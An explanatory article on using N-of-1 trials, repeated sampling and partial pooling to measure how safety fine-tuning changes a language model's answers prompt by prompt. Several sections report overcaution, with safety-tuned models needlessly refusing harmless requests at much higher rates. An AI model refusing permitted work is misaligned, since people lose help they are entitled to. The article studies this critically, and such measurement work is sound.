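# Measuring the effect of safety fine-tuning on individual prompts and users: N-of-1 trials and partial pooling

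## Trials on a single unit and the effect of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model meant to make its answers less harmful. Developers usually judge its effect by comparing the model's average scores on a large set of test prompts before and after the training. In an N-of-1 trial, a method from clinical medicine, one patient takes two treatments repeatedly in random order, and the comparison holds only for that patient. The same method can measure how safety fine-tuning changed a model's answers to one prompt or to one user. A statistical model can then combine many such trials, so that the estimate for each prompt or user also draws on data from the others.

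### What safety fine-tuning changes

A language model writes an answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights after the main training. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment aimed at requests about weapons can also shift its answers to a question about kitchen knives.

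The plainest recipe uses two piles of examples: harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training pushes down as

L = α · L(harmful) + (1 − α) · L(harmless)

Each L on the right is the sum, over one pile of examples, of the negative log-likelihood of the desired answers, which is large when the model gives them little probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α puts more emphasis on refusing but may make the model less useful on harmless requests. Because each L is a sum, it can fall even when the loss on some examples rises, so minimizing the training objective doesn't guarantee an improvement on any single prompt.

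Some safety fine-tuning has a goal other than refusal. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models with "safe-completions", which targets the safety of the model's output instead of classifying users' intentions as acceptable or unacceptable. Under this approach a careful partial answer may be the right response, so the outcome used throughout is whether the answer is *acceptable*, not whether the model refuses.

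A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A person, a program or another language model applies the rule, and the score is the share of answers that pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, compares the new model with earlier ones on difficult conversations from real use. Its main figure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the response and the model's actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI also measures needless refusals of legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect safe completion rate. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. The company built the test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not describe average traffic.

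Averages of this kind depend on the choice of prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked Llama-8B, a small open model, through fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, a task unrelated to safety. Compared with the original, the finished model gave harmful answers at a much lower rate on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but at a higher rate on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

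Measured harmful-response rates also depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with twelve versions of its instructions. The harmful-response rate measured for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording the instructions without changing their structure could shift it by 20 percentage points. A fine-tuning run could easily have a smaller effect than that, so any comparison of two model versions needs to use the same judge and instructions for both.

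### One prompt, many answers

The same model can refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next, because the software draws tokens at random. Yet evaluators often put each prompt to the model once and treat the result as a fixed property of the prompt. Larsen (2025), *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts twenty times to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones.

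The twenty attempts covered four temperatures (a setting that controls the randomness in each draw), so some of this variation comes from changing the setting. But at the highest temperature alone, about 13% to 24% of prompts changed label within five attempts. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to small numerical differences in the hardware and to noise in the judge. These are small models, and the percentages may not hold for the largest ones. Most prompts got the same label every time.

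At given settings, a prompt has some probability of getting an acceptable answer. This probability is close to 0 or 1 for many prompts and well in between for some. Safety fine-tuning changes it, but one answer from before fine-tuning and one from after are weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of the change.

### The N-of-1 trial in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem with statins, drugs that reduce heart disease and that many patients blame for muscle pain. If one of these patients stops the pills and feels better, that proves little, because pain comes and goes and the patient knows about the change. In *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021) gave each patient a separate trial of six two-month periods, three on a statin and three on a matching placebo, in random order. The trial was double blind: neither the patient nor the clinicians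 knew which pill was in use, so expectation could not favour one side. Patients rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 every day, but only in the last week of each period, so that the previous treatment had time to wear off. This is called a washout, and other trials achieve it with a gap in which the patient takes nothing.

Repetition matters as much as random order. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, explain that a patient who takes each treatment only once provides no valid estimate of an individual effect, because the data don't show how much the patient would have varied on the same treatment. People who appear to respond at a first crossover often fail to respond at a second.

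Hogben and Sim published a blinded trial of this kind on one patient in 1953, but it drew little attention. The method reached a wide readership in 1986, when Gordon Guyatt's group at McMaster University in Canada described a man with badly controlled asthma who was taking theophylline along with other drugs. After two pairs of theophylline and placebo periods, he ended the trial early because the difference was plain to him. The group then broke the blind and found that his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. This account comes from *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017), which Guyatt co-wrote.

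N-of-1 trials appealed to doctors because a conventional trial estimates the average difference between groups given different treatments, while a doctor treats one patient, who may resemble nobody in the trial. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, adds that it is impossible to observe how the same patient would have fared at the same moment on the other treatment. An N-of-1 trial works around this by averaging over many periods of one person's life. This works only when the effect recurs, so Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, list among the requirements a stable condition, a fast-acting treatment and no carryover (an effect that persists into the next period).

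The McMaster service completed 57 trials in its first two years and reached a definite answer for 88% of the patients. Mirza and colleagues recount that it closed because preparing matched placebos and questionnaires was too much work for ordinary practice. Few clinicians today know the design. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025), *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, count just over 2,000 patients enrolled in published trials.

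Running the same trial on many patients gives an average effect and shows how much patients differ. In the statin series, the average difference across 151 patients was −0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14, so the statin did not make symptoms worse overall. Yet 17 of the 113 patients who finished and received their results had scored at least one point worse on the statin. It is harder to tell whether the drug harmed those 17, because with three periods on each side, some gaps of that size would occur by chance even if the statin had no effect on anyone. Schmid and Yang found a clearer split when they analysed a series on diets for children with inflammatory bowel disease, where certain diets reduced pain on average but only some of the children benefited.

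### From patients to prompts and users

The clinical design carries over to a language model part by part.

| In the clinic | Trial on a prompt | Trial on a user |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One prompt | One user |
| Drug or placebo | Model version after or before fine-tuning | The same two versions |
| Treatment period | One sampled answer | One session |
| Symptom score | Judged answer | Judged answers from the session |
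| Blinding | The judge does not know which version wrote the answer | Neither the judge nor the user knows |
| Washout | A fresh conversation for every answer | A gap between sessions, or discarded early answers |

N-of-1 trials are easier to run on prompts than on patients. The weights stay fixed during the trial, the new version takes effect at once, and nothing carries over from one conversation to a fresh one. Each period takes seconds, compared with two months for the statin patients, so most of the labour that closed the McMaster service is unnecessary. Users are more like patients because they remember earlier sessions and change what they ask, so carryover is a problem again. Ten answers from one session also can't replace answers from ten sessions, because the user's mood and task are the same throughout.

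In these terms, an ordinary before-and-after benchmark run, with one answer per prompt from each version, is a crossover with a single period on each treatment. It can estimate an average effect, but for any one prompt it has the weakness that Konigorski and colleagues describe. Developers already pair answers from two versions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically to estimate overall rates of disallowed content.

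Some notation fixes the quantities. A *unit* is the prompt or the user on which a trial runs, and the letter i stands for any one of them. The two model versions are the *arms*, 0 for the version before the intervention and 1 for the version after it. Write p_i0 and p_i1 for the probability that unit i gets an acceptable answer in each arm. The *individual effect* is the difference

δ_i = p_i1 − p_i0

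The effect lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that fine-tuning made the outcome worse for that unit. A worse outcome would be a more dangerous answer to a harmful prompt or, usually, a needless refusal of a harmless one. When the unit is a user, the two probabilities refer to that user's mix of requests.

The *average effect* μ is the mean of the δ_i over a stated population of units. The population needs stating because a different set of prompts can reverse the sign of μ, as the Llama-8B comparison showed. The *spread of effects* τ is the standard deviation of the true δ_i around μ. The number of *repeats*, K, is the number of independent answers sampled from each arm on a prompt. These quantities all describe one pair of model versions. More repeats make the comparison between those two versions more precise, but they cannot show what a second run of the same fine-tuning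 recipe would have produced.

### Partial pooling

Suppose a prompt gets 6 acceptable answers out of 10 before fine-tuning and 8 out of 10 after. The estimate of δ_i is +0.2, but its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is also about 0.2, so the data are consistent with a large gain, no change or even a small loss. An analyst who takes each unit's estimate at face value, which Daza calls "no pooling", will mistake a good deal of noise for gains and harms. Assigning every unit the average effect removes the noise but rules out the differences that the trials are meant to find. Partial pooling instead shrinks each unit's estimate towards the group mean. The shrinkage is greater when the unit has little data and when effects vary little across the group. If the average effect μ were +0.05 and the spread τ were 0.1, the simplest version of the calculation would move this prompt's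 estimate from +0.20 to about +0.08. A Bayesian mixed model estimates μ and τ from the same data and applies the shrinkage. Using other units' data in this way is justified only if the units are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks some of their effects as different from the others.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full procedure to a safety intervention. The closest recent work is *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), which compares fine-tuned models with their originals but reports mean rates. Clinical researchers have used both repeated trials and pooled analysis on patients. In work on language models, Larsen sampled each prompt repeatedly but did not compare a model before and after an intervention.

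## How an average gain can contain individual losses

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts. Fine-tuning raises the chance of an acceptable answer by 10 percentage points on 60 of them and lowers it by 10 points on the other 40. The average effect is

μ = (60 × 10 − 40 × 10) / 100 = 2 points

The average would also be 2 points if every prompt had gained 2, or if four prompts had gained 50 each and the other 96 had not changed.

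| What happened to the 100 prompts | Average effect μ | Spread τ | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gained 10 points, 40 lost 10 | +2 points | 9.8 points | 40% |
| All 100 gained 2 points | +2 points | 0 | 0% |
| 4 gained 50 points, 96 did not change | +2 points | 9.8 points | 0% |

An analyst who knew the spread τ as well as the average μ could tell whether the gain was uniform, but could not tell 40 losses from four large gains, because τ is 9.8 points in both cases. The share of prompts harmed depends on the whole distribution of effects. If the analyst assumed a bell curve, they would estimate that share at about 42%, which is close to the truth when 40 prompts lost and badly wrong when none did.

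The share harmed is also a rough measure, since a prompt that lost 1 point counts as much as one that lost 60. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* therefore adds the average size of the losses, counting zero for every unit that did not lose. If 60 prompts gain 10 points each and 40 lose 10 points each, the gains average 6 points over all 100 prompts and the losses average 4, so the benchmark shows a gain of 2 points. Real updates can also mix gains and losses in this way. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found that two newer open models had higher average accuracy, although many items got worse while many others improved.

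### Reversals and differences in size

Effects can differ in size without differing in sign. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, a paper on clinical trials, calls the variation quantitative when a treatment works in the same direction everywhere but more strongly in some groups, and qualitative when it helps some groups and harms others. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives tamoxifen as an example of quantitative variation. The drug helps patients with early breast cancer whether or not their tumours have oestrogen receptors, but helps more if they do.

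Which of two prompts improved more can depend on the scale. A prompt that goes from 50% to 60% acceptable answers gains 10 percentage points, while one that goes from 90% to 95% gains 5. But the second prompt improved more when measured in odds (the chance of an acceptable answer divided by the chance of an unacceptable one), because its odds grew by a factor of about 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the first. Both prompts improved on either scale. Some differences in the size of gains are also unavoidable, since a prompt already at 98% can gain at most 2 points.

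Differences in the sign of the effect matter more for a release decision than differences in its size. If every effect is positive, the new version is better on every prompt, and only the size of the improvement is uncertain. If some effects are negative, releasing it means accepting worse answers to some prompts in return for better answers to others.

### Scoring answers before averaging them

Whether an effect is a gain or a loss depends on which answers count as good. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts the question "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Suppose fine-tuning makes a refusal 10 points more likely on both. Scoring refusals gives an effect of +10 on both questions, while scoring acceptable answers gives a gain of 10 points on the first, a loss of 10 points on the second, and an average of zero.

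Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had judge models sort answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Those labels turn into a score once the type of prompt is known:

| Judge's label | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Safe compliance | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Unsafe compliance | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

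Across the 21 open models, rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives a real example of results moving in opposite directions. The company tested the model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and on 61 permitted but sensitive ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, the refusal rate on malicious requests rose from 76.60% to 92.37%, while the success rate on permitted requests fell from 97.33% to 91.55%. The share of acceptable answers therefore rose by about 16 percentage points on malicious requests and fell by about 6 on permitted ones.

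With equal numbers of malicious and permitted requests, the two changes average to a gain of about 5 points. But the average is positive only if malicious requests make up more than about 27% of the mix, and a security professional who sends only permitted requests would expect a loss. Sonnet 5 differs from its predecessor in much more than its safety training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times but published only the average rate for each group of 61 prompts, and either group may include prompts that changed in the opposite direction from the group's average.

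A combined score can hide such a trade-off even when lower is better for each of its parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* averages the success rate of attacks on harmful benchmarks with the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a rise in needless refusals can cancel out a fall in successful attacks. Whether the two rates deserve equal weight is a value judgement, which readers can make for themselves if the rates are reported separately.

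A yes-or-no score doesn't record how severe a bad answer is. If an answer goes from very dangerous to mildly dangerous, it counts as unacceptable both times and the measured effect is zero. OpenAI's safe-completion training penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the remaining failures became less severe. A developer who cares about severity needs a graded score as well.

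### What an A/B test leaves open

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns each user at random to one version. Suppose 60% of users have a good outcome with the old model and 65% with the new one. To describe how many users such a change makes worse off, Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, defines the *fraction negatively affected* as the share of people who would have a good outcome with the old model and a bad one with the new.

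Give every user one fixed outcome under each version. Some users do well with both versions and some do badly with both. Others are helped by the change or harmed by it. The test measures two sums:

good with the old version = good with both + harmed = 60%

good with the new version = good with both + helped = 65%

Subtracting one from the other shows that the helped outnumber the harmed by 5% of all users. It does not show how many there are of either. The harmed all have a bad outcome with the new version, so they cannot exceed the 35% of users who do badly with it. They also had a good outcome with the old version, so they cannot exceed 60%. Nothing in the data prevents their share from being zero. In general, if p_0 and p_1 are the rates of good outcomes across all users with the old and new versions,

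max(p_0 − p_1, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p_0, 1 − p_1)

Three very different populations would produce the same test result:

| | Fewest harmed | The two outcomes are independent | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with both | 60% | 39% | 25% |
| Harmed | 0% | 21% | 35% |
| Helped | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| Bad with both | 35% | 14% | 0% |

A larger test would measure the 60% and the 65% more precisely, but the share of users harmed could still be anywhere from 0% to 35%. Random assignment doesn't narrow that range, because each user's outcome is still observed under only one version. Kallus proves that the data determine the share harmed only when the outcome under one version is certain within each group the analyst can observe. For instance, if every user would do well with the old version, then everyone who does badly with the new one has been harmed.

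Background information about users can narrow the range. Suppose half the users are beginners, whose rate of good outcomes rises from 30% to 50%, and half are experts, whose rate falls from 90% to 80%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%. But at least 10% of the experts, or 5% of all users, must have been harmed. Applying the upper limit to each half separately shows that at most 30% of beginners and 20% of experts could have been harmed, or 25% of all users. The range for the share of users harmed therefore shrinks from 0–35% to 5–25%.

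Kallus did this with data from a French experiment on job counselling, where the outcome was finding work within six months. For a switch from standard benefits to either public or private counselling, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero without background data on the participants. With that data it was above zero, which means the switch would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

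Assumptions can narrow the range further. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) considers a positive correlation between the two outcomes, meaning that people who do well with one version tend to do well with the other. This is often plausible because a patient in good general health is likely to do better on either treatment. In the 60% and 65% example, it lowers the upper limit on the share harmed from 35% to 21%, the figure for independent outcomes. But an A/B test can't check the correlation, for the same reason that it can't count the people harmed. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) suggests varying such an assumption over a range of values and reporting how much the answer changes.

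### Why prompts are easier than people

Each user in an A/B test sees only one version of a language model, but an evaluator can have both versions answer the same prompt many times. With enough answers, the evaluator can estimate δ_i for that prompt as precisely as needed. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a language model to simulate survey respondents, says one of the main advantages of such experiments is that the researcher can always observe the same simulated person with and without the treatment.

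Enough repeats on enough prompts would reveal the share of prompts with a negative δ_i. No A/B test can reveal the equivalent share of users. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) drew 50 answers per item to compare versions of commercial models. With few repeats, counting the negative estimates would badly overstate the harm, and the mixed model has to correct for this. If a prompt has a 50% chance of an acceptable answer from both versions, ten answers from each will show an apparent loss about 41% of the time.

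Repeated sampling still cannot show what the other version would have written in one particular conversation. The bounds on the fraction negatively affected assume that each person's outcome under each version is fixed, but a language model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) cites work going back to the 1980s in which each individual has a distribution of possible outcomes under each treatment. The probabilities p_i0 and p_i1 describe these distributions for a yes-or-no outcome.

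When outcomes are random, "harmed" has two meanings. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) defines *counterfactual harm* as an outcome worse than the same person would have had on the other treatment. *Interventionist harm* is a worse expected outcome than on the other treatment, given what is known about the person beforehand. An experiment can measure expected outcomes, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under both treatments.

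If fine-tuning raises a prompt's chance of an acceptable answer from 60% to 80%, its δ_i is +0.2, so fine-tuning did not harm it in the interventionist sense. Yet a user who asks once may get a bad answer from the new version when the old one would have given a good answer. For this prompt, the formula for the bounds puts the frequency of such conversations between 0% and 20%. If the two versions draw their answers independently, the frequency is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%.

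Giving both versions the same random numbers does not settle the matter, because it changes only how the answers are paired and leaves each model's own probabilities the same. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), who developed this technique in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found that it can cut the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%.

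In a simplified case, each version draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives an acceptable answer when the number is below its success probability, which is 0.6 for the old version and 0.8 for the new. If both use the same number, the new version never fails where the old one succeeds. If the new version uses 1 minus the old version's number, it fails where the old one succeeds in 20% of conversations. If they draw their numbers independently, the figure is 12%. Each version behaves the same on its own in all three cases, so the share of conversations harmed depends on how the evaluator pairs the numbers.

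The case for caring about counterfactual harm is stronger for people than for prompts. Wu and colleagues compare a drug that saves 80% of patients and kills the other 20% with one that saves 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. Both have an average effect of 0.6, but they argue that a doctor should hesitate over the drug that kills. Sarvet and Stensrud reply, in effect, that medicine does not ordinarily apply this standard. A doctor who prescribes a treatment that trials found as good as the usual one has taken due care, even if some patients would have done better on the usual one. The disagreement depends partly on whether each patient really has a fixed outcome under each treatment, which *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes as a working assumption. That assumption fails for a prompt answered by random sampling, and δ_i is the natural measure of harm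 there.

The possible share of users harmed depends on which sense of harm is used. In the A/B test with rates of 60% and 65%, at most 35% of users can have suffered counterfactual harm, but almost 95% could have a negative δ_i. If slightly more than 5% of users went from never having a good outcome to always having one, everyone else could have lost a tiny fraction of a point and the average would still rise by 5 points. Counting only losses above a stated size, such as 5 points, excludes such small losses.

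## What repeated sampling shows about individual prompts after a model changes

Two studies from 2026 sampled many answers to each prompt from an old and a new version of a model, a design that closely resembles a series of N-of-1 trials. Both used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and both compared successive releases, which differ in much more than safety training. They show how often a new version does worse on individual prompts even though its average improves. There is less evidence on safety training itself, and most of it is averaged over groups of prompts.

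### Three GPT upgrades, fifty answers per question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They analysed the upgrades from 5.4 to 5.5, from 5.5 to Sol, and from 5.4 directly to Sol. They used 900 questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH hard) and 300 prompts with precise instructions that a program can check (IFBench). Each model answered every question 50 times, in separate conversations and at the same settings, for a total of 135,000 answers.

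Xu and Wu counted a question as changed if it met two criteria. First, the difference had to be significant under Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both versions had the same chance of success. Because they ran hundreds of these tests, they used a stricter significance threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the flagged questions. Second, the share of correct answers had to differ by at least 20 percentage points. They called a question "practically equivalent" if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and called the rest "inconclusive".

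| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change (points) | Improved | Regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
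| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. Even on the mathematics problems, which had the largest average gain (7.3 points), 6 out of 100 problems got reliably worse.

Random variation in the answers can't explain these shares. Xu and Wu pooled each question's 100 answers from the two versions, randomly split them into two sets of 50, and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles the procedure flagged no questions.

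The "regressed" column counts only large losses, so it understates the share of questions harmed. With 50 answers per version, a question that starts at 50% correct has to move by nearly 30 points for the change to be statistically significant. Lowering the size threshold from 20 points to 10 therefore added at most one percentage point to the share of losses in any row. A question that truly lost 10 points would usually be classified as inconclusive or practically equivalent.

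The size of the measured change also depends on the scoring rule. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it when the checker ignored small differences in format. This upgrade might therefore break a program that reads the model's output without a human reader noticing any change.

The shares of changed questions in the table would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models had room to change. They tried eleven candidates and required that, for at least 35% of a sample of questions, one or more of the models gave correct answers between 10% and 90% of the time. Well-known benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro fell short, with between 7% and 27% of questions in that range. On an ordinary benchmark, models answer many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time,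 and many safety prompts also produce the same outcome every time.

The other limit is that Xu and Wu sampled the versions one after another, collecting all the answers from GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.5, then Sol, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. If OpenAI's service changed during those two weeks, the change would look like a difference between versions, and shuffling the answers could not reveal it. On the mathematics problems, 23% changed in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so the second upgrade must have undone some of the first. GPT-5.5 may have been unusual on those problems, or something may have been unusual about the days on which they sampled it.

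A refusal test in *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own outputs, gives reason to take such session effects seriously. The test put 50 requests to each stored version of a model, four times each. Three runs of this test on the same versions gave changes in the refusal rate of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the second change was statistically significant, and an evaluator who had done only that run would have reported a loss of safety.

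### Ten answers per question and a single margin of error

Cacioli compared two pairs of much smaller open models: Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times per question. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli flagged 21% of questions as reliably changed for Llama (11.0% better, 10.3% worse) and 28% for Qwen (15.3% better, 12.7% worse).

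The method comes from clinical psychology, where the Reliable Change Index tests whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For question i it is

RCI_i = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / S_diff

where S_diff is the standard error of a difference between two scores. Cacioli flagged a question when the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. The weak point is that S_diff is one number for all 2,000 questions: 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. These values put the cut-offs at differences of about 0.17 and 0.11. Since accuracy over ten answers moves in steps of 0.1, both cut-offs amount to the same rule, which is to flag any question whose score changed by two answers or more.

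The right standard error depends on the question. If both versions have the same probability p of a correct answer, the standard error of the difference over ten answers each is √(2p(1 − p)/10). The chance that an unchanged question gets flagged follows from the binomial distribution:

| True accuracy of both versions | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 50% |
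| 90% | 0.13 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.04 | under 1% |

So the rule would flag half of the unchanged questions that the model answers correctly half the time. The common error is too small for these questions because it averages over the whole benchmark, and most questions had almost no noise. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times.

Cacioli lists the constant error as a limitation and suggests a hierarchical Bayesian model as a remedy. But the paper calls the index conservative, because a version with separate errors for different levels of difficulty flagged more questions. The binomial calculation shows that the index flags questions in the middle of the range too readily.

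Many of the flagged changes were still far too large to be noise. The median change was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, whereas an unchanged question at 50% accuracy would shift by 50 points or more only about 4% of the time. This is good evidence that large gains and losses occurred, but not that the totals of 21% and 28% are right. The Llama total also conflicts with another count in the paper. It corresponds to 426 questions, but the breakdown of the 952 questions that were not stuck at 0% or 100% lists 321 that improved and 270 that got worse, or 591 in all. A subset can't contain more changed questions than the full set, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

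Cacioli also compared the counts with what random relabelling of the versions would produce. Qwen's 306 gains exceeded the 95th percentile of the relabelled counts, which was 299, but its 254 losses did not. This doesn't show that the losses were noise. The relabelling worked on blocks, and the threshold of 299 is what results from swapping all of a question's answers between versions at once. Such a swap keeps the size of every change and randomizes only its direction, so each of the 560 flagged questions is equally likely to count as a gain or a loss. Gains and losses then always add up to 560, so they could not both exceed 299 even if every change were real. The test shows that Qwen's gains outnumbered its losses by more than chance would explain, but finding how many of the losses were noise requires shuffling individual answers, as Xu and Wu did.

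*Regression towards the middle* also complicates the pattern. Among the Llama questions with initial accuracy of 0% to 20%, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those with 80% to 100%, 105 got worse and none improved. This is partly because a question that starts at 90% can fall a long way but rise by only 10 points. Luck also contributes, because some questions scored 9 out of 10 on a good run and would tend to score lower in a second sample even from the same model. An analyst can remove this effect of luck by sorting questions by their accuracy in one half of the old model's answers and measuring the change from the other half.

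Cacioli argues that regression can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect every subject alike. Llama declined in physics but improved in law, psychology and economics, whereas Qwen declined in law and improved in the other three. The two families also mostly changed on different questions, and the correlation between their changes was only 0.11 across the 431 questions that could be compared. A list of questions on which one family's update hurt performance would therefore be a poor guide to where the next family's update will hurt it.

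### What one answer per version misses

Few evaluators collect 50 answers per prompt, so Xu and Wu checked what they would have found with only one. For each question, they drew one of each version's 50 answers at random and compared the two. The nine rows of their table contain 202 reliable losses, counting a question once for each upgrade that damaged it. The single answers showed no change in 105 of those cases, went from right to wrong in 87, and went from wrong to right in 10, so that a loss looked like a gain.

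Visible flips were also poor evidence of a loss. Of the 175 pairs that went from right to wrong, 87 came from questions with a reliable loss, 26 from questions that were practically equivalent, 8 from questions that had reliably improved, and 54 from questions with inconclusive results. Cacioli similarly found that answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes that the index had flagged, although the index is itself an unreliable standard.

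This affects how to read studies that count flips, which are answers that change between right and wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) studied prompt optimization, in which one model rewrites the instructions given to a second model to raise the second model's score. The weights stay the same. In five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. On 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay evidence, the new instructions gave GPT-4o-mini 8 new right answers and 9 new wrong ones, for a net loss of one. Each result comes from a single run, so an unknown share of the flips is noise.

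Repeatedly sampling only the prompts on which the old model was unsure would save effort but miss some losses. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the old model's low confidence predicted which correct answers would become wrong. They used open models, with one answer per version at temperature zero. Low confidence predicted the losses only partly, and the link weakened on harder tasks.

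### Refusals of harmless prompts after safety training

None of these results concerns safety behaviour. Only 10 of Xu and Wu's 135,000 answers were refusals. The best-documented harm of safety fine-tuning is a rise in needless refusals, which researchers usually report as an average.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) compared an open reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two safety-tuned versions of it, one tuned with SafePATH and the other with STAR-1. The original model fulfilled 28% of openly harmful requests, and neither tuned version fulfilled any. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

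These are group averages, but they put a minimum on the share of individual prompts that lost points. No prompt can lose more than 100 points, so if a group's average falls by about 40 points, at least 40% of its prompts must have lost something, allowing for a few points of sampling error. The averages don't show which prompts lost points or how much each one lost.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting model and the training data. *STAR-S* (2026) applied STAR-1 to a related model with 14 billion weights, and refusals on XSTest rose only from 10.4% to 14.4%. *STAR-1* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that adding up to 915 harmless look-alikes of the harmful training requests raised the share of harmless prompts that the models did not refuse from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026)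 used a different training method and found that needless refusals almost vanished when the training set grew from 500 examples to 3,000. An effect measured on one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about another pair, even when the training method has the same name.

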